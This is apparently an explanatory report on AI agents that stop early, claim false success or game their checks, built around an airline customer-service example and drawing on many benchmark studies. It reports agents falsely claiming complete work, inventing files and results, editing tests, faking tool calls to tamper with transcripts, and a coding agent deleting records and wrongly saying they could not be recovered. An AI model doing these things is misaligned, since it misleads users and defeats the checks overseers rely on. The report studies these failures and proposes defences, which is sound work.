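An agent can also stop for reasons unrelated to the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to stop when it neared the limit of its context window. Such a stop looks the same to an observer as any other.

Agents also stop early when they have plenty of context left. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues had twelve models review collections of files that fitted comfortably in every model's context window. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. They cite studies in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early even when they could have continued.

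Agents sometimes stop even though the reason to continue is already in the prompt. In one telecom run that Wang and colleagues describe, the customer needed an internet speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The agent had a measurement of 27.5, but it called the `done` function, and the harness ended the run.

### Loops that never end

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) distinguishes premature termination from "termination miss", in which an agent has produced its final answer but keeps reasoning or calling tools. An agent that can't reach its goal may also go on indefinitely, as AutoGPT did when it repeated subtasks. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains that this happens when no effective limit covers the loop. The main frameworks for building agents offer such limits. LangChain caps the number of iterations, for example, and OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error when a run exceeds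 its maximum number of turns.

A limit on turns is crude, because it lets a stuck agent use up its whole allowance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends five independent conditions for ending a run:

1. A check confirms that the goal is met.
2. The agent reaches a fixed number of steps, typically 20 to 50.
3. The run uses up its budget of tokens, time or money.
4. The last few steps have produced no measurable progress.
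5. An error occurs that no retry can fix, such as a missing password.

A run that stops because the agent is no longer making progress has not succeeded. To detect this, the harness can check for three identical outputs in a row, a repeated error message, or a test score that has stopped improving. If an airline's agent searches for a seat on flight HAT001 and finds it full three times, the harness can end the run and pass the problem to a person. The harness needs an exception for agents that have a good reason to wait, such as one that checks every minute whether a payment has cleared.

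A limit may end a run before the agent can report. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot under limits on tool calls and time. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim about the outcome in 70 of its 75 attempts, and a limit had ended 69 of those. Three of Claude Opus 5's attempts in Claude Code had already succeeded when a limit ended them. The harness should report that the run reached a limit and treat the outcome as unknown until someone has checked it.

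### Tasks that cannot be done

An honest agent with an impossible task should stop and say so. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 200 such tasks to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. They broke a tool, left out the necessary information, or asked for a file that didn't exist. There were five setups with 40 tasks each:

| Problem | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average | Range |
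|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | Answered anyway | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Answered anyway | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is next to it | Answered from the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| There is no download tool | Left out the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Left out the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

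In the last setup, in 45% of runs on average, agents saved a file with invented contents on the computer and gave no hint that it wasn't the real one. GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but always labelled it as synthetic. It still wasn't generally reliable, because when the download tool was missing, it failed to mention the problem in 72.5% of runs.

Small changes to the instructions made the agents disclose failures much more often. Many of the tasks with a broken tool or an uninformative file required the answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which leaves little room for "I couldn't open the file". When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of undisclosed failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems lowered it by 33 to 48 points, but they still failed to disclose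 25% to 50% of failures. The airline should therefore give its agent an explicit way to report that it couldn't do the job, but shouldn't assume the agent will use it.

### False success in customer service

The airline's agent will more often face a feasible request that it gets wrong. Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* counts how often agents then claim success, using 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The official evaluator failed 1,730 of the runs. Of these, 616 were false successes, which is 36% of the failures and about 6% of all runs. They were common in two of the three domains:

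| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. False successes made up about 10% of all runs in the airline and retail domains and 0.4% in telecom. They made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, and in its written reasoning it tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

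Advani classified the failures by searching each closing message for phrases. "Successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Human labels matched this method's on 91.5% of 200 runs. But the method doesn't distinguish a false statement from a true one that covers only part of the job. The GPT-4o agent that swapped the jigsaw and left the wrong address on the other order could count as a false success, even though the exchange it announced was real. Some of the 616 are probably omissions of this kind.

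The figure for telecom may be low because the simulated customer there can also act on the system and see its state, for example by checking whether their phone has a signal. An agent may be less likely to claim it has fixed a problem when the customer can contradict it. This explanation is promising but unproven, because only one domain works this way, it produced only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ in other respects. For example, telecom agents may hand more problems to a human, which the search counts as an honest failure. A better test would give airline customers a live view of their booking and change nothing else.

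Advani also reports that false successes made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. This figure comes from 1,879 failed runs with older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The sample excludes two of the four agent designs because they never reported failure. It also excludes 1,042 runs with the other two designs that ended without a status. If all of those runs failed, counting them would lower the share of false successes to about 49%.

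### Why the judges missed them

Advani asked five models to judge a sample of the customer-service runs. None separated false successes from real ones well, and the best AUROC was 0.64. Checklists, step-by-step instructions and even the benchmark's full description of the task didn't raise it above that.

Advani thinks judges do poorly because they treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. Removing that message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.64, but the gain should have been much larger if the message were the whole problem. The transcript may also contain too little evidence, or the judges may fail to compare the actions with the request.

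Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. All five judges rated runs with honest failures as more likely to have failed than runs with false successes. Advani takes this as a sign that confident language misled them, but it is reasonable to be more certain of a failure that the agent has admitted. The judges also scored poorly on AppWorld, with an AUROC of at most 0.54, but that test contained only failed runs. A perfect judge would have called every run a failure and had no reason to rank one above another.

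A much simpler program did better on the customer-service runs. It counts words and pairs of words in a run, gives more weight to the unusual ones, and learns from labelled examples which of them go with false success. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC was about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half the flagged runs were false alarms. At these rates, if 70 of 1,000 runs were false successes, a person would read 100 flagged runs, find about 50 of the false successes, and miss the other 20.

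The program learns the wording typical of failed runs in one business, including product and tool names. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to 0.69 or lower. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought a simple version back up to about 0.79 to 0.83. An airline could therefore use such a program to choose runs for review, but only after labelling some of its own. The program doesn't check booking records, so it can't confirm that a particular refund was paid.

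### What newer agents claim when they fail

CodeActionBench gives a more recent picture. Its agents had 25 robot tasks, such as stacking objects or handing one from arm to arm, with three attempts at each. Their instructions were to call `done` when the task was complete or they couldn't proceed, and to state whether they had succeeded. Lyu and colleagues compared these claims with the verdict of a hidden evaluator:

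| Agent | Successes | Failures | Failures claimed as success | Failures admitted | Failures without a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 55 | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | 37 | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 34 | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 |

GPT-6 Astra's 15.0% is only three attempts out of 20, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. Its claims of success were still more often correct than those of Claude Opus 5, because it failed less often. Of the 57 attempts it called successful, 54 (95%) were, compared with about 73% for Claude Opus 5 in either harness.

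These rates are lower than most of those Guo and colleagues found, but the comparison doesn't establish that agents have become more honest. The robot tasks were possible, and the `done` call required the agent to say plainly whether it had succeeded. Guo and colleagues broke the tools and often required an answer in a format that left no place to report failure.

Recent models still do badly on long and tedious work. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, agents had to report the scope of their reviews. When they had left files unread, they falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, failed to mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it only 19.6% of the time. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

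The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates don't apply to everyday requests.

### Reports from real use

The best-known case outside a laboratory is from 2025. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells it from an account in Fortune. An investor spent days building a product with Replit's coding agent and wrote his most important restrictions in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created about 4,000 fake user records. When he asked whether the data could be recovered, it falsely told him no.

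In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A user asked Claude Code to go through 80 files one by one. It opened only 11 but returned a full report on all 80. This anecdote is second-hand, but it closely resembles what Smyth and colleagues measured.

Developers have disclosed this problem themselves. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks, such as editing code that didn't exist. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among GPT-5.6's misbehaviours in its documentation, and that Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

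It is hard to estimate how common this is in everyday use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions, and inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the breakdowns it found, according to Smyth and colleagues. But it counted a breakdown only when the developer objected, so the figure excludes false reports that developers believed.

### Mistake, training effect or deception

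Guo and colleagues call an agent's report deceptive whenever it implies more success than the run achieved. That definition includes an agent that misreads a date and sincerely reports success. In ordinary use, deception also requires that the speaker knows the claim is false and intends to mislead. Nobody can observe an agent's intentions directly, but several kinds of evidence can help show whether it meant to mislead.

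The trajectory shows what information the model had. If the airline's booking system returned "updated" for a change it never saved, the agent's false report is an ordinary mistake. But in one of Guo and colleagues' runs, the agent searched a document for a drug's dose, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose, even though that record was in its prompt. This makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it doesn't show an intention to mislead, because a model can generate a plausible answer without using everything in its prompt.

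Experiments can test explanations for false reports of success by changing one thing at a time. If an agent is simply mistaken, clearer information about failures should correct its reports. Chen and colleagues tried a limited version of this with their robots, and it helped some models but hardly helped others. If the agent reports success because its instructions leave no other way to finish, giving it a way to report failure should help. Removing the fixed answer format did reduce hidden failures considerably. When models claimed success after making no progress, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether they misjudged the result or were just ending the episode in a default way.

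Training could produce false reports without any intention to deceive. Suppose a grader sees only the final message and prefers "I reviewed all 80 files" to "I reviewed 11". Training will then favour the first message whether or not it is true. OpenAI similarly attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. This doesn't seem to have solved the problem, because the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

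Smyth and colleagues suggest another possibility. Training tasks may be so easy that the model always does the work it reports, so training never penalises the habit of reporting completion whether or not the work is done. The habit causes trouble only later, on tasks where the work is long but claiming to have finished it still takes little effort. They didn't test either explanation. One could do so by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that sees only the final report and the other with a grader that sees the whole trajectory, and comparing their false claims.

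Efforts to cut costs can have a similar effect. After an AMD director audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and called the tool "lazy", Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise, according to Nolan. Such issues might explain why an agent does less work, but they don't explain why it would claim to have done all of it.

The strongest evidence of deception would be reports that change depending on whether the agent expects someone to check them. The closest case here comes from the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that agents expecting a scorer to read their transcripts had tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of fake tool calls, which are much harder to explain as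 a mistake than an unread file is.

Training seems the most plausible explanation for the more common false reports, since models from many companies produce them without being told to mislead. The published account of the Replit case isn't enough to tell whether the agent meant to deceive. It may have created the fake records as a cover-up or as the kind of test data that coding agents routinely create, and it may have been wrong about the recovery rather than lying.

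### A report that someone can check

A user can catch a false report without knowing why it is false, but only if the report contains something to check. The message "Your flight has been changed successfully" gives the user nothing to check, because the agent could have written the same words after a failed update.

One approach is to require evidence before the agent may stop. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests a method called evidence-carrying termination on 22 tasks, with runs that started from an incomplete state. In 66 runs, agents using it never stopped without adequate support, while agents using a comparison method did so in 40. The method added an average of only about one decision and a quarter of a cent per run. On new types of fault, it again prevented all unsupported stops but barely improved completion, with 31 of 36 runs completed compared with 30 for the other method.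 These results come from only a few tasks, so they may not hold more widely.

For the airline, the most useful evidence is the booking record, read back after the change. The harness should fetch this record and copy it into the report itself, so that the model can't misquote it or supply one from memory. A finished report might look like this:

```text
Status: done
Request: move the Friday flight to Saturday and refund any difference
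Action: one update_reservation_flights call on reservation r
Record after the change: HAT001, 18 May 2024, Philadelphia to LaGuardia,
  economy, $186
Refund on record: $3 to the card the traveller chose
Approval: the traveller's "yes", with a link to the message
Not checked: whether the money has reached the card
Reason for stopping: the agent sent its final message
```

The status line needs other options, such as "partly done", "could not be done" and "stopped at a limit". The line for things not checked matters because the airline's record can show a refund before the money reaches the traveller's account. For a larger job, the harness can compare what the user requested with what the tools did. In Russell's example, it could have printed "files requested: 80, files opened: 11" above the agent's account of all 80 files.

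The agent may still write "done" after a failed update, but the record below that message would show 17 May. The traveller could then see the mistake without knowing anything about databases.

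## When the agent passes the check but misses the goal

Checking the booking record catches a false "done" only if the agent can't make the record look right without doing the work. Suppose the airline's check reads a field called `refund_status`, and one of the agent's tools can edit that field. If the payment system is down, the agent could set the field to "issued", and the check would pass even though the traveller has received nothing. This is *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a check in a way that defeats its purpose. Here, unlike in a false success, the record matches the agent's claim.

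An honest error can leave the same record. If the payment tool wrongly returns "issued" and the agent copies this into the field, the agent has relied on bad evidence, much as in self-validation drift. Reading the trajectory can help distinguish the two cases, as it can with false reports.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses "unearned pass" for any run that gets credit without meeting the requirement. In one example, an agent retrieved only the opening fragment of a web page about artworks, then claimed that the page directly stated the list entry it needed, and the benchmark gave it credit. The paper treats this as skipped verification and probable fabrication, but not as reward hacking, because nothing in the run showed that the agent was targeting a weakness in the grading.

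### How training can strengthen the habit

A check tests a few facts that are normally true when the goal is met, such as the value of the refund field. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. If the score depends only on whether the check passes, a shortcut that passes scores as high as work that meets the goal.

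Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 1% of its runs, shortcuts pass 90% of the time, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. If each round of training weights the two kinds of run by how often they pass, the odds of a shortcut triple every round. After five rounds, the odds have risen from 1:99 to 243:99, and the agent takes the shortcut in about 71% of its runs. If honest attempts passed 80% of the time instead, it would take the shortcut in under 2% of its runs after five rounds. Real training is messier, but shortcuts should spread fastest where the honest work is hard and the check is weak.

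*Gaia2* (2026) describes a case from training. The researchers rewarded the agent using their benchmark's checker, which includes a language-model judge. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code-like text into its tool calls, which led the judge to accept wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this behavior.

Comparisons between finished models also suggest that reinforcement learning encourages agents to exploit checks, but they are less conclusive. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and their initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, exploited the checks 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training used reinforcement learning. Their later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the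 effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also isn't enough by itself to make a model exploit checks, since Claude Opus 4.5's training included it and Thaman recorded no exploits by that model on the standard tasks.

### Tests that contradict the task

It is usually hard to tell from a pass whether the agent did the work. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got around this by making an honest pass impossible. They took programming problems from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter, self-contained problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. There were two versions:

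- In the *one-off* version, one test expects a wrong result. For example, the task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, and a test requires it to reject 7.
- In the *conflicting* version, an added test contradicts an existing one, so the same input must give two different results.

For the SWE-bench problems, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the original human fix or the unchanged program could pass, which left 349 problems. The agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by writing a program that violated the written task or by changing the tests.

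GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench problems and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% of the conflicting ones for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Rates were much lower on the shorter problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including treating the tested input as a special case and writing programs that gave a different answer the second time they received the same input.

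Passing a faulty test proves that an agent violated the task's requirements, but not why. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 justified matching a faulty test by citing "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation when an agent edits a test after being explicitly told not to.

### Skipping steps when an honest route exists

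The agents in ImpossibleBench could only fail, stop or cheat. Thaman instead gave 13 models tasks they could complete honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Software checked the record of each run for six kinds of exploit. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The most common kind of exploit, at 31%, was skipping required steps, including verification steps, or inventing their output. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. It read the checking program, found that the program never loaded the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission given the time available. Models that show their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, often on grounds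 of efficiency.

Exploits became more common when honest solutions took more steps. Thaman made the tasks harder, with more data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and every model's exploit rate rose. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, which is too small a change to mean much alone.

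Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with more cheating on problems that were easier in their original form. The two results are compatible. In Thaman's tasks, extra difficulty makes solving the problem honestly less attractive than taking the shortcut. In ImpossibleBench, an agent can't pass honestly, and one that finds the original problem easy may sooner reach the point where the faulty test is the only one it still fails.

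Rates also rose sharply when Thaman linked five steps into one job. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so the agent can't confirm its own result. Thaman thinks this makes the agent more likely to take shortcuts. Rates levelled off at six and seven steps, which suggests length alone isn't the cause.

### An 11-hour or a 270-hour model

Cheating can badly distort a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any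 other public model it had tested in the same harness.

METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

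Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol might cheat more or less often with different wording. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result.

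### Correct bookings, broken rules

In customer service, a check can miss a lot even when the agent does nothing to evade it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined runs that τ-bench had recorded as successes. They multiplied the benchmark's score by six further scores, each 0 or 1, so a single violation turned a success into a failure. The six scores measured whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, made claims that matched its actions, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions.

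| Model and domain | Recorded success | Success with no violation | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The last column is a share of the recorded successes. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the benchmark's own measure but lower once violations are counted.

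One of the airline cases closely resembles the running example. A customer wanted to move a trip from Atlanta to Philadelphia to the next day. Kimi-K2-Thinking made the right change, the database matched the expected outcome, and the run got full marks. But the agent told the customer that the second flight left at 5 p.m., although the tool's output gave 11 p.m. The customer had also asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate. When the booking system rejected this, the agent sent the $2,580 refund to a gift card without asking.

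These violations matter to customers, but they can pass because τ-bench's check doesn't cover most of what the agent says. Most of them are not evidence of reward hacking, since the agent can't see the evaluator and quoting the wrong departure time doesn't help it pass.

GPT-5 judged which runs contained violations, including its own runs. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed 124, or about 95%. Their review measures false alarms but not the violations GPT-5 missed. The confirmed cases also include a few in which the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act, which is hardly the agent's fault. The method also treats every violation alike, so misdescribing an insurance rule counts as much as charging the wrong card. The range of 27% to 78% is therefore better evidence of how often the database check misses violations than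 of how many customers were harmed.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

Software tests also miss problems. In March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

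Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

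Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, neither of which the tests checked. In an earlier comparison, METR (2025) tested one model on 18 larger tasks and looked for missing tests and documentation as well as faulty code.

The agents in the 2026 study couldn't revise their work after a review, which human programmers normally can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR thinks better prompts or feedback could fix many of the problems, but an agent that works unattended and stops when the tests pass won't get that feedback.

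### Checks that reject good work

A check can also fail work that meets the goal. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appears in the task, so solutions that used another name crashed.
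- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and required features that the task didn't mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% rate of flaws doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems have no flaws, the 82 flawed ones are about 16% of all 500, which is more than the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI estimated. METR's maintainers examined failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, so that result doesn't contradict the audit.

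Faulty tests can also reward the wrong ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning drew on a later version of the software that included it. OpenAI concluded that all the models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

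Customer-service benchmarks have similar faults. In one τ-bench run that Cao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered the customer a new booking, which the policy allows. The customer agreed, but the simulation ended before the agent could make the booking, and the run passed. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the evaluator required the database to be unchanged.

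Flaws like these probably do more harm in training than in a benchmark. A test that rejects correct solutions is an accidental version of an ImpossibleBench problem. If developers use it to assign rewards, they reward only runs that depart from the written task.

### Remedies and their costs

Zhong and colleagues and Thaman measured how well several remedies work:

| Remedy | Effect on cheating | Effect on honest work |
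|---|---|---|
| Instructions to stop if a test is wrong | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short conflicting problems | No significant change |
| A way to give up and call a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12% on conflicting SWE-bench problems, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Relatively small loss |
| Hidden tests | Fell to near zero | Fewer problems solved |
| Tests that the agent can read but not edit | Fell most for models that usually edit tests | Better than with hidden tests |
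| Protected files, stricter checks and less file access | Fell from 6.5% to 0.8% across Thaman's models | 83.2% before, 82.8% after |

The wording of instructions greatly affects how often agents cheat on short problems. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict, so some of the cheating under that prompt was arguably obedience. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt didn't ask them to pass all the tests. Even when explicitly told to stop and explain the conflict, o3 cheated 33% of the time. On the longer SWE-bench problems, stricter wording had less effect, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

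In those longer runs, the agents already had instructions to stop, but the harness kept prompting them for another attempt. Giving up became effective for the OpenAI models when they could end the run by requesting human intervention. The airline's agent needs the same option when the payment system is down. This option has little downside if somebody answers the request, although an agent may also give up on tasks it could have finished. The airline should also be careful with automatic retries, because allowing several submissions raised average cheating from 33% to 38%, while honest success rose only from 80% to 83%.

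Hiding the tests keeps the agent from tailoring its work to them, but the agent then has to work out every requirement from the description. If the description omits a function name that the tests require, an honest agent can fail. This may partly explain why hidden tests lowered honest performance. Anyone who hides a check should first make sure that a person can pass it using only the written task.

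Protecting the check seems to offer the best tradeoff, since Thaman found no significant loss of honest success. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives an example for code. Its checker rebuilds the program from the agent's source files and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the score. If fewer tests run than expected, the agent gets zero. The airline could similarly make `refund_status` read-only for the agent and check the payment system's record.

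Developers should also try to defeat their own checks before relying on them. In an audit described in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 looked for ways to pass 1,860 terminal tasks without solving them, and succeeded on 409 (22%). The agents were told to find shortcuts, so this figure measures how many checks are weak, not how often agents cheat in normal use. To measure how often agents cheat, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants a shortcut and uses software to record whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) points out that the recorded rate is a lower bound, because an agent may cheat in a way the software doesn't monitor.

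Checking the agent's process can catch some of the remaining failures. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read the trajectories of runs in which agents had cheated. These monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench problems, and they sometimes classified cheating as legitimate because of the agent's excuses. Where the airline can write hard rules, they are more dependable than monitors. For example, the harness can block a change of refund method unless the customer has approved the new method since the last error.

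Training a model with a monitor's verdict as the reward may also teach it to hide its cheating from the monitor. For this reason, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning. METR adds that it might worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection.

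## Estimating the chance of success and deciding what to review

Protected checks and monitors still miss some bad work, so someone has to inspect the results, and few people have time to inspect them all. If the agent gives each result a probability of success instead of just reporting "done", the reviewer can start with the doubtful ones. This works only if the probabilities are roughly right, and so far they mostly aren't.

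### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a result is correct, L the cost of a failure that nobody notices, and C the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost when

(1 − p) × L > C

Suppose an undetected fault in a program costs $100 and an engineer's review costs $40. The review is worth its cost if the chance of failure is above 40%, so the engineer should review results whose estimated chance of success is below 60% and skip the rest.

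The rule assumes that a review finds every failure in time to prevent the loss. If reviewers find only a share d of the failures, the left side becomes d × (1 − p) × L. At a 65% chance of failure, a perfect review saves $65 on average, but one that finds 60% of failures saves $39, slightly less than the review costs.

Some parts of a job can be worth reviewing when others are not. Suppose an agent books a traveller's seat and issues a $3 refund, and a clerk can check either one for $2. If a traveller who arrives without a seat costs the airline $250, checking the seat is worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 0.8%. Checking the refund is worthwhile only if refunds are wrong more than two thirds of the time.

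### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether agents can give usable estimates of the chance of success. One agent attempted each of 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines across four files on average. Separate agents running on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. They could read the project's files but not run code. One saw only the task, one saw the work in progress, and two saw the finished change. One of those two was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

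The table gives the average estimate, with the AUROC in brackets:

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Suppose accepting a failed result loses $100 and a review costs $40. GPT-5.2-Codex estimates a 73% chance of success, which implies an expected loss of $27 without a review, so the engineer skips it. The true success rate is 35%, so the expected loss is actually $65 and the engineer should have done the review. Over 100 such results, skipping every review would cost $6,500, while doing every review would cost $4,000.

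Reviewing only the changes with low estimates would have missed most of the failures. After an ordinary review of the finished change, 72% of the failed changes got an estimated chance of success of 70% or more, so an engineer who checked only changes below 60% would have skipped all of those.

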